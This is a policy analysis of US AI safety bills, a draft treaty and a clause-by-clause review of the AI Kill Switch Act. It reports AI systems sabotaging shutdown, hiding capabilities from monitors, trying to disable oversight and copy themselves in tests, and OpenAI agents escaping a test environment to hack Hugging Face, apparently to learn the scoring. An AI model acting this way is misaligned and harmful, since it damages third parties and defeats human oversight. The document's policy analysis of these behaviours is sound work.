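Mandatory audits work earlier, because an outside body examines the developer or its models on a schedule set by law. Obernolte, a sponsor of the Frontier Act, has also circulated a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "independent verification organization" and acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation among the draft's defined terms. Those definitions would determine who may audit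 and what counts as a pass. An audit forbids very little, though, unless the law also bars a company from releasing a model that fails.

Under licensing, the government sets the standard and a company needs its approval before training or releasing a model. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill proposed licensing, and Humans First asked Trump for something similar in its May 2026 letter. Government standards without a licensing requirement may not be binding. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, pointed out that companies could ignore them.

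A pause halts all development above a stated level, however careful the company is, until a condition is met. A ban on superintelligence has no built-in end, though some versions have conditions. In a statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. An international agreement would extend a pause or ban to companies in other countries.

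| Demand | What it forbids | When it takes effect | Who enforces it | Groups that back it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown power | Running a system after an order to stop it | In an emergency | Federal government | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Mandatory audits | Operating without an outside examination | On a schedule set by law | Auditors, with a federal agency behind them | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute |
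| Licensing | Training or releasing a model without approval | Before training or release | Federal agency | Center for AI Policy (until 2025), Humans First |
| Pause | All development above a stated level | At once, until a condition comes true | Federal agency | Future of Life Institute (2023 letter), Irreplaceable |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building or releasing it | At once | Federal agency and criminal courts | ControlAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Future of Life Institute |
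| International agreement | Whatever its members agree to forbid, in every member country | Once enough countries join | Member governments, through inspections and sanctions | ControlAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI US |

### Why ControlAI rejects both data-centre bans and deregulation

Another way to slow AI is to stop companies from building data centres. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on new ones, which he had announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The moratorium would last until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The conditions in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) go well beyond safety. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive federal subsidies. Local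 people could reject them, and union labour would have to build them.

ControlAI opposes this moratorium, although it too fears superintelligence. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue first that it would not work. Companies that could not build new data centres would either build abroad or spend the money on better algorithms and run the results in the data centres they already have. To show that algorithms matter, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model like GPT-2 may once have cost around $43,000 and now costs about $73. Some of that fall comes from cheaper and faster chips, so it overstates the gain from algorithms alone. The argument does show that limiting data centre construction only loosely limits what AI can do, though a supporter of the moratorium could accept all of it and still want the delay.

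Their second argument is that the moratorium would be unilateral disarmament. They separate superintelligence from its "precursors", such as computing power and today's AI systems, which have ordinary military, scientific and economic uses. In their view, a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence on its own, because nobody could control it anyway, but it would lose real power by giving up the precursors on its own, and China would have no reason to follow.

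Leahy and Alfour are just as hostile to deregulation. They say American AI companies already weaken the country's security by publishing key techniques, protecting their systems poorly and selling access to models that Chinese developers then copy. They also say the companies would keep pursuing superintelligence if left alone. Their examples vary in quality, and the one about a new Anthropic model reaching China rests on what the essay calls a rumour. Most of the examples are also reasons for export controls and better security, which a legislator could support without supporting a ban.

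ControlAI's own proposal is an international agreement that binds its members only once a critical mass of countries has joined, so no country has to go first. Members would monitor one another, and a country that broke the rules would face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. But nothing happens until the governments with the most to lose agree. Until then, a group with this demand has no American statute to show for its work unless it also asks for a domestic ban.

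### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill also contains nearly every other demand in the table. It would pause advanced AI development, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to license later development, give the department shutdown powers, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

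The definition of superintelligence narrowed during September. The first summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A fair number of people would say that existing chatbots already meet that definition. The sponsors' announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government, even if it is worse than people at most things.

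Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the bill uses computing power to decide whom the pause covers. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, an advanced AI system under the House bill is generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations on whole or decimal numbers). The secretary of the new department would adjust the figure every year.

For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and its base model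 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and further training brought the total to around 4 × 10²⁴. So the bill would miss DeepSeek-R1 but cover Llama 3.1, which is older and generally weaker. It would also miss OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their flagship models. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold. OpenAI's Astra and its rivals of autumn 2026 are almost certainly above the threshold too. Efficient models from smaller developers are harder cases, and their number will grow each year unless the secretary lowers the threshold.

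The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the safety rules that the bill requires. The Standard reports that, during that time, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. Companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released. But the rule against modification, read literally, would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous ability, which the sponsors surely do not want.

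"Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, because hardly any federal department is. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, senators who disliked the agency held up its first director's confirmation until July 2013. Opponents of the AI department would have the opposite incentive, since every month without a secretary would prolong the pause. A president who wanted the pause to continue could extend it by filling posts slowly.

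Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that after the pause, developers would submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before public deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable.

Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This clause got little attention, but it may have the widest reach. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said on a press call that the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input. But current models already lie to their users at times, despite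 their developers' efforts. If the department took any capacity to deceive as enough, the clause would ban products that millions of people use. If it set a high bar, the department would largely decide for itself what the clause covers.

The bill would penalise people as well as companies. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so an engineer should not go to prison for an honest mistake. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. It could also face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces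 Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Who supports the bill, and who helped write it

The sponsors' announcements and summary don't name any outside group as an author of the bill. Yudkowsky and Soares's book influenced Casar, but that doesn't show that they drafted his bill. Lobbying reports for October to December, the first full quarter after the bill's introduction, are due on 20 January 2027 and should at least show which groups worked on it.

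The endorsements the sponsors did publicise came from individuals. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted two of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that people close to the technology take the danger seriously, but it doesn't give the bill lobbyists or members to telephone Congress.

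The clearest public campaign by an organisation comes from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, asks people to tell their members of Congress to pass the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI declined to back it. Steinhauser told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that his group wanted a more measured approach.

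ControlAI favours banning superintelligence even in one country alone, but its published reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. The domestic pause would restrict precursors before any other country had agreed to do the same, and Leahy and Alfour object to the data-centre moratorium for the same reason. ControlAI could therefore have good reasons not to endorse the bill, even if it wants the same outcome.

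### A testing bill and a draft treaty

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is older and much more modest. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer that refused would not be allowed to deploy its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day it deployed the system anyway.

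The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders and Casar threshold. CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site, notes that the energy secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve. The programme would look for loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, erosion of civil liberties and "scheming", which roughly means an AI system hiding what it is doing from the people in charge of it, and would assess how close systems were to superintelligence. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would then have to give Congress a plan for a permanent framework, including proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing.

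This bill leaves the hardest decision to a later Congress. If a system looked alarming in testing, the department would have evidence but no general power to ban it. That is a serious gap for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But a bill that starts with gathering information can attract a conservative Republican and a Democrat as its two leading sponsors, and it would leave the federal government with staff who know how to test models.

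At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

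Because the two countries don't trust each other, most of the design concerns verification. The coalition would trace AI chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, that limit might be low enough. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitored level in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the forbidden one. A cheater would need many more chips, and would then be easier to find.

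The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, so that developers could not get more out of the permitted computing. This answers ControlAI's point about limits on buildings, but it has a serious drawback, because governments would be policing what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They also concede that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse.

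The three texts catch quite different models:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Draft treaty | Sanders and Casar | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Over the limit | Not covered | Not covered |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Over the limit | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Over the limit | Covered | Not covered |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Over the limit | Covered | Covered |

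"Over the limit" means nobody could train such a model again. The treaty's threshold is the lowest because Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to keep improving, and because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

### Objections to bans and pauses

Superintelligence is hard to define in law. "Human cognitive performance" might mean that of an average person or of the best expert in each field, and "most domains" depends on how someone divides up the domains. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition by a member of the public, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. Medicines and securities are examples. But a ban may be useless by the time everyone agrees that a system is superintelligent.

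How much the vagueness matters depends on what the definition is used for. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence, but mainly to tell the Department of Energy what to study, so a poor definition would waste some testing. Sanders and Casar attach prison terms to their definition. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison would ask them to. A sponsor could answer much of this objection by having the department list prohibited systems in advance and punishing only people who ignored the list.

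Legislators' most ready objection is that China would keep going. "China's not going to stop," Guthrie said at the October event, and he thought a global pause would be hard to enforce. The advocates' own estimates partly support him. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a domestic pause long enough to staff a department would probably lose the United States its lead.

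Sanders replies by pointing to Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. That precedent supports seeking a treaty much better than it supports going first, because Reagan signed the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles only after the United States had put such missiles in Europe. Both sides then removed theirs under inspection. Even some company leaders accept slowing down if others do too. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

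A ban on superintelligence holds up better against the China objection than a pause does. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing and may be its first victim. But if it can be controlled, whoever builds it may dominate everyone else, which is how Trump talks about it: "whoever wins superintelligence wins". People who disagree about China are often disagreeing about whether superintelligence is controllable, which no fact about China will settle.

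Another objection is that strict rules entrench the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. The 10²⁵ threshold protects most small companies. Reaching it would take about 3,200 H100 chips running for three months, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, before salaries and failed experiments. Very few start-ups train anything that large from scratch. But many small firms adapt large open models, and the Sanders and Casar pause would forbid fine-tuning a covered model such as Llama 3.1. It would also let today's leading firms keep selling the models they have released while nobody could train a competitor. The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause, and barely applies to a shutdown duty limited to the biggest developers.

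Critics also say that Congress should deal with the harm AI already does, such as to workers and children, before it turns to hypothetical machines. Guthrie similarly urged his colleagues to start with the immediate threat, meaning cybersecurity and bioterrorism. Some demands serve both purposes, since an audit can check for weapons knowledge as well as loss of control, but a ban on superintelligence does much less for people AI has already hurt.

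Talk of extinction does not seem to crowd out other worries among the public. Hoes and Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and stayed just as worried about present harms. Committee time is more limited than public concern, though, and a committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the spring to superintelligence cannot use that hearing for child safety.

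### Asking for little or asking for everything

A group could ask for a small law first and build on it. Small laws are easier to pass, and later efforts can draw on what they produce, such as incident reports or officials who understand the models. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty comes with a plan for reaching it in stages. But a small law can reduce the pressure for a larger one. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, at sea and in space. Public alarm about fallout faded, and the superpowers went on testing underground until the early 1990s. Opponents may also demand something in return for a small law, most obviously the preemption of stricter state laws, which could leave the group with fewer limits than it started with.

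Asking for everything keeps the message honest if the group believes that nothing less will do. It may also make smaller demands look reasonable. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours on an outing with young offenders, and about a sixth agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly counselling, which everyone refused, and then asked for the outing, half agreed. But the effect depends on the same person making both requests and visibly conceding something, so ControlAI cannot use it while declining to support lesser measures. Senators also have donors to consider, so they may respond differently from students who feel guilty about saying no.

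One group's extreme demand may help another group's moderate one. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), tested its influence in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate faction, along with a description of a second faction that was either moderate or radical. When the second faction used radical tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderate faction as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

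The experiments are not evidence that the Sanders and Casar bill helps the Kill Switch Act. They varied both the second faction's tactics and how radical its agenda was, and only the tactics drove the effect. A ban on superintelligence is a radical agenda, but its supporters pursue it through bills, petitions and press calls. The study also measured what ordinary people thought of a group right after reading about it, not how legislators treated a bill.

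The radicals may lose support even if they help others. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement that carried it out. Together, the two papers suggest that smashing windows would reduce support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and perhaps slightly increase it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, but neither group could adopt this as a plan.

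Climate politics provides evidence about radical demands that is much closer to the AI case. Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, studied the campaign by Aroneanu's old organisation, 350.org, to make universities sell their fossil-fuel investments. As that demand entered the American debate, milder ideas such as a carbon tax gained attention and legitimacy, while the demand made limited progress. However, the study examined what people discussed at a time when many other things were changing, and the United States still has no federal carbon tax.

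At an October event, Guthrie and Lieu both rejected a pause and endorsed a kill switch. Lieu's support can't have been a response to the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, because he introduced the Kill Switch Act six weeks before they announced the ban. Guthrie may have found it useful to look moderate by comparison, but the Hugging Face hack would explain his interest just as well.

The ban could also hurt milder proposals. Its sponsors are on the left, and one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". A Republican who sees every AI safety proposal as a step towards that agenda will oppose the mild ones too. Moderates benefit only if legislators can tell them apart from the radicals, which is not easy when the groups are small, share some donors and have similar names. Moderate groups therefore have a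 practical reason to put their disagreement on the record, as Steinhauser did on the day the ban came out.

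## Writing the text: the AI Kill Switch Act clause by clause

Guthrie and Lieu could both back a kill switch in October 2026 without agreeing on who could use it. A statute has to specify that, as well as which companies it binds, what counts as an emergency and how long an order lasts. Advocates had drafted one set of answers two years earlier.

### The emergency powers in the 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its model bill on 9 April 2024 and, in *Model Legislation* (2024), invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it. Most of the bill set up permits and a new federal agency to issue them, but it also contained emergency powers, which Zvi Mowshowitz went through section by section in *RTFB*. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, officials could suspend permits, seize model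 weights, limit access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. They could also take any other lawful action that the agency's head thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to do what they could to comply faced 10 to 25 years in prison.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called these powers "dictatorial" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the agency's head could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months without asking the president, and that guards could take over buildings and equipment once the president declared an emergency. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024) did not dispute the seizures but replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.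 By that account, one appointed official could still have stopped every frontier developer in the country for two months.

Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but defended the ones in this bill. He asked whether a president who decided that an AI system was an imminent threat to the country should wait for Congress to pass a law. He expected the government to act regardless, and thought it better to have rules in advance. He showed the bill to an acquaintance with experience in politics, who thought it well drafted but considered it a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could do the work.

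### Which companies the bill covers

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, relies on an existing agency and does not provide for permits, seizures or prison terms. The copy of the text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated ten days before he and Moran introduced the bill. The bill would add a section to the part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary of homeland security would act through CISA's director. CISA already has experience helping companies deal with cyberattacks, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the bill provides no money for the new work.

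The bill covers a company only if it runs an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year, and the company must offer the technology to outsiders through a hosted service or an interface that other software can call. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

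Most of the other federal bills set their thresholds in training operations. A dollar threshold is easier for a legislator to picture and for an auditor to check against invoices. New York's legislature chose the same $100 million threshold in 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is between the Sanders and Casar threshold of 10²⁵ and the Hawley and Blumenthal threshold of 10²⁶.

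The amount of computing that a dollar threshold allows also changes with prices. If rental prices halved, a developer could use 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching it. The bill doesn't fix a date for the "prevailing" price, so a model might drop out of coverage after a few years because computing got cheaper.

Three invented developers show how the tests work together:

| Developer | Computing cost of its model | Revenue from it last year | Does the bill cover it? |
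|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $180 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| Birch | $400 million | $120 million | No, because it earned too little |
| Cedar | $60 million | $900 million | No, because its computing cost too little |

Birch probably has the most powerful model of the three. Even if its revenue for 2027 passed $500 million in March, the bill would not apply to it until January 2028, because only the previous calendar year's revenue counts. The revenue test exempts start-ups and limits the bill to companies with the staff to comply, but a model can be dangerous before it makes money.

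Cedar has found a cheap way to train a good model, as DeepSeek did. If Cedar had instead adapted an open model that cost somebody else $150 million, its status would depend on whether the other developer's computing counts towards Cedar's system, which the definition leaves open.

A worse gap in the revenue test may be accidental. The $500 million must come from "such technology", which could mean one AI system or all of a company's covered systems together. If it means one system, Alder's next model will have earned nothing in the year before its launch, so the bill will not cover it in its first months, when people know least about its faults. Developers replace their best models so often that the law would then mostly govern models close to retirement. A court might well reject that reading, but a drafter could rule it out by having the test count the combined revenue from all of a company's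 covered systems.

The definitions may also cover more companies than the sponsors intended. A company can qualify by running a product that incorporates someone else's model, so a large software firm that earns $500 million from an assistant built on OpenAI's technology might be covered. That firm could cut off its own customers but not shut down the model.

The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each update would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities that matter for national security, and how developers release their model weights. These updates could fix all of the gaps without another act of Congress, but they could also let an administration that dislikes the law narrow the definitions to exclude most companies. The 90-day deadline is also very optimistic, since CISA took two years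 just to propose rules after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in March 2022.

### The switch and the 15-day report

By the same 90-day deadline, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would need these abilities in place beforehand so that they could use them in an emergency.

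Separately from the four, the bill lists milder measures, such as throttling a system (slowing it down), disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps, but may decide against it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) puts throttling first in its summary, even though it is not one of the four. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of the milder measures as things companies would have to be able to do, which overstates the bill.

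The milder measures deserve a firmer place in the Act. Officials who can only turn a system off will hesitate, because a mistake would do so much harm, and the company will fight every order. With milder measures, officials could restrict one dangerous capability on weaker evidence, and a mistake would do less harm.

The secretary would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, but these are not due until 180 days after enactment. Companies would have to install their switches three months before CISA had to publish its advice on how to build them. The bill does not require companies to test their switches. A company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law. This rule is sensible for a late form, but it applies to the whole section, so a company whose switch failed during an emergency could argue that it had just discovered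 a technical defect.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident to the secretary after learning of it. Moran had already been working on incident reporting, and introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). California's frontier AI law also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days gives engineers time to find out what went wrong, but it is too long for an emergency power, because the secretary cannot respond to an incident that nobody has reported. A short notice within a day, followed by the full report, would serve both purposes.

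The bill exempts the non-public information in these reports from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. Companies will probably report more candidly as a result, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether CISA acts on what it learns.

### What counts as an incident

Outside testing, four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
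- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of the last are the system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor, or obtaining its own weights without permission.

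Only the second kind requires anyone to suffer harm. A system that evades monitoring is dangerous before it does any damage, and a law that applied only after deaths would be useless against the fastest accidents. The harm threshold is low compared with the New York bill's, which was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The sabotage clause doesn't specify who must commit it, so an employee or a hacker who disabled the switch would also trigger the law. This makes sense because the switch would be just as useless whoever disabled it.

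Before ordering anything, though, the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". MacKenzie, announcing ARI's support, likewise described shutdown orders as coming after a serious incident. This requirement protects companies from officials who act on speculation. It also means the secretary cannot use the Act to stop a developer from releasing a model that the developer's own tests show to be dangerous. The Frontier Act would allow earlier action. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an outside assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model within 72 hours to the Secretary, who then considers an emergency order.

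### Orders, appeals and fines

The secretary of homeland security must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their consent. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company then carries it out. Anadolu Agency points out that Homeland Security would get no access to developers' servers and no switch of its own. A government switch connected to every major AI system would be an attractive target for hackers.

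The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what the system did), warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Keeping the weights saves the evidence and makes it possible to restore the system later. CISA then checks compliance by audit or inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

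A company has 48 hours after the secretary issues an order to petition for reconsideration. The secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition counts as denied if the secretary doesn't respond. Petitioning does not suspend the order. The company can also challenge the order within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Violating the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. Even the larger fine might not persuade a company to turn off a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, because that system brings in more than $20 million a day. The secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court can then order the company to comply. Executives who defied the court would risk jail for contempt, even though the bill contains no prison terms.

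Courts may strike down the fines as drafted. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fraud penalties through its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. H.R. 9917 would likewise let Homeland Security hold the hearing and set the fine. The government could answer that, unlike fraud, failing to keep an off switch for an AI system is a new legal wrong that Congress may assign to an agency.

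### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents built on those models left the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and states that OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

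Lieu's office cites the hack as a reason for the bill and claims that the bill addresses the problems the hack caused. OpenAI is certainly large enough to be covered, but it is less clear whether the models involved are. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions two of them. Lieu's office names GPT-5.6 Sol, while Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no outside customers and earns no revenue, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol was new in 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so the law would not cover it either if the revenue test applied to each system separately.

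Another obstacle is that incidents count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Excluding such results makes sense because, if they all counted, a company could have fewer covered incidents by testing less.

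The Hugging Face hack began in a test, but the agents went on to reach another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended at that point. OpenAI could reply that this was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that the test had told the models to attack. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". But nobody had directed the agents at Hugging Face. The government would have a fair case, but it would be arguing over definitions when it most needed to act.

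Even if the government won every argument, the 15-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI became aware of the incident. The report would have been due on 4 August, about three weeks after the attack ended. An order on 20 July could have made OpenAI keep its records and stop the models, if it had not already done so, but it could not have protected Hugging Face because the attack was over.

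The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, which makes the poor fit less surprising. Two amendments would fix most of the mismatch. One would count any test incident that affects people or systems outside the test, and the other would cover models that a large developer runs internally.

### The export-law episode

The sponsors' other example is Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, according to Lieu's office, had such advanced hacking abilities that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. Export law governs which countries and foreign nationals may receive American technology, so it is a strange tool for taking a dangerous product off the domestic market. It also gives the company little protection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company facing a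 shutdown would be better off under H.R. 9917, which provides a 48-hour petition and names a court of appeal.

As drafted, however, the bill would probably not have authorised that shutdown. The sponsors said the problem was what the models could do, but the bill covers a dangerous capability only if the model conceals it or something else goes wrong. The bill also doesn't restrict Commerce's export powers, so Commerce could keep using them whenever Homeland Security lacked grounds to act under the bill. The episode is good evidence that the government will improvise when it has no suitable law.

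### Senator Kennedy's alternative

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a much smaller measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies rather than the government would be responsible for using it. Kennedy was thinking of a system that improves itself until people lose control of it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy considered the bill imperfect but necessary.

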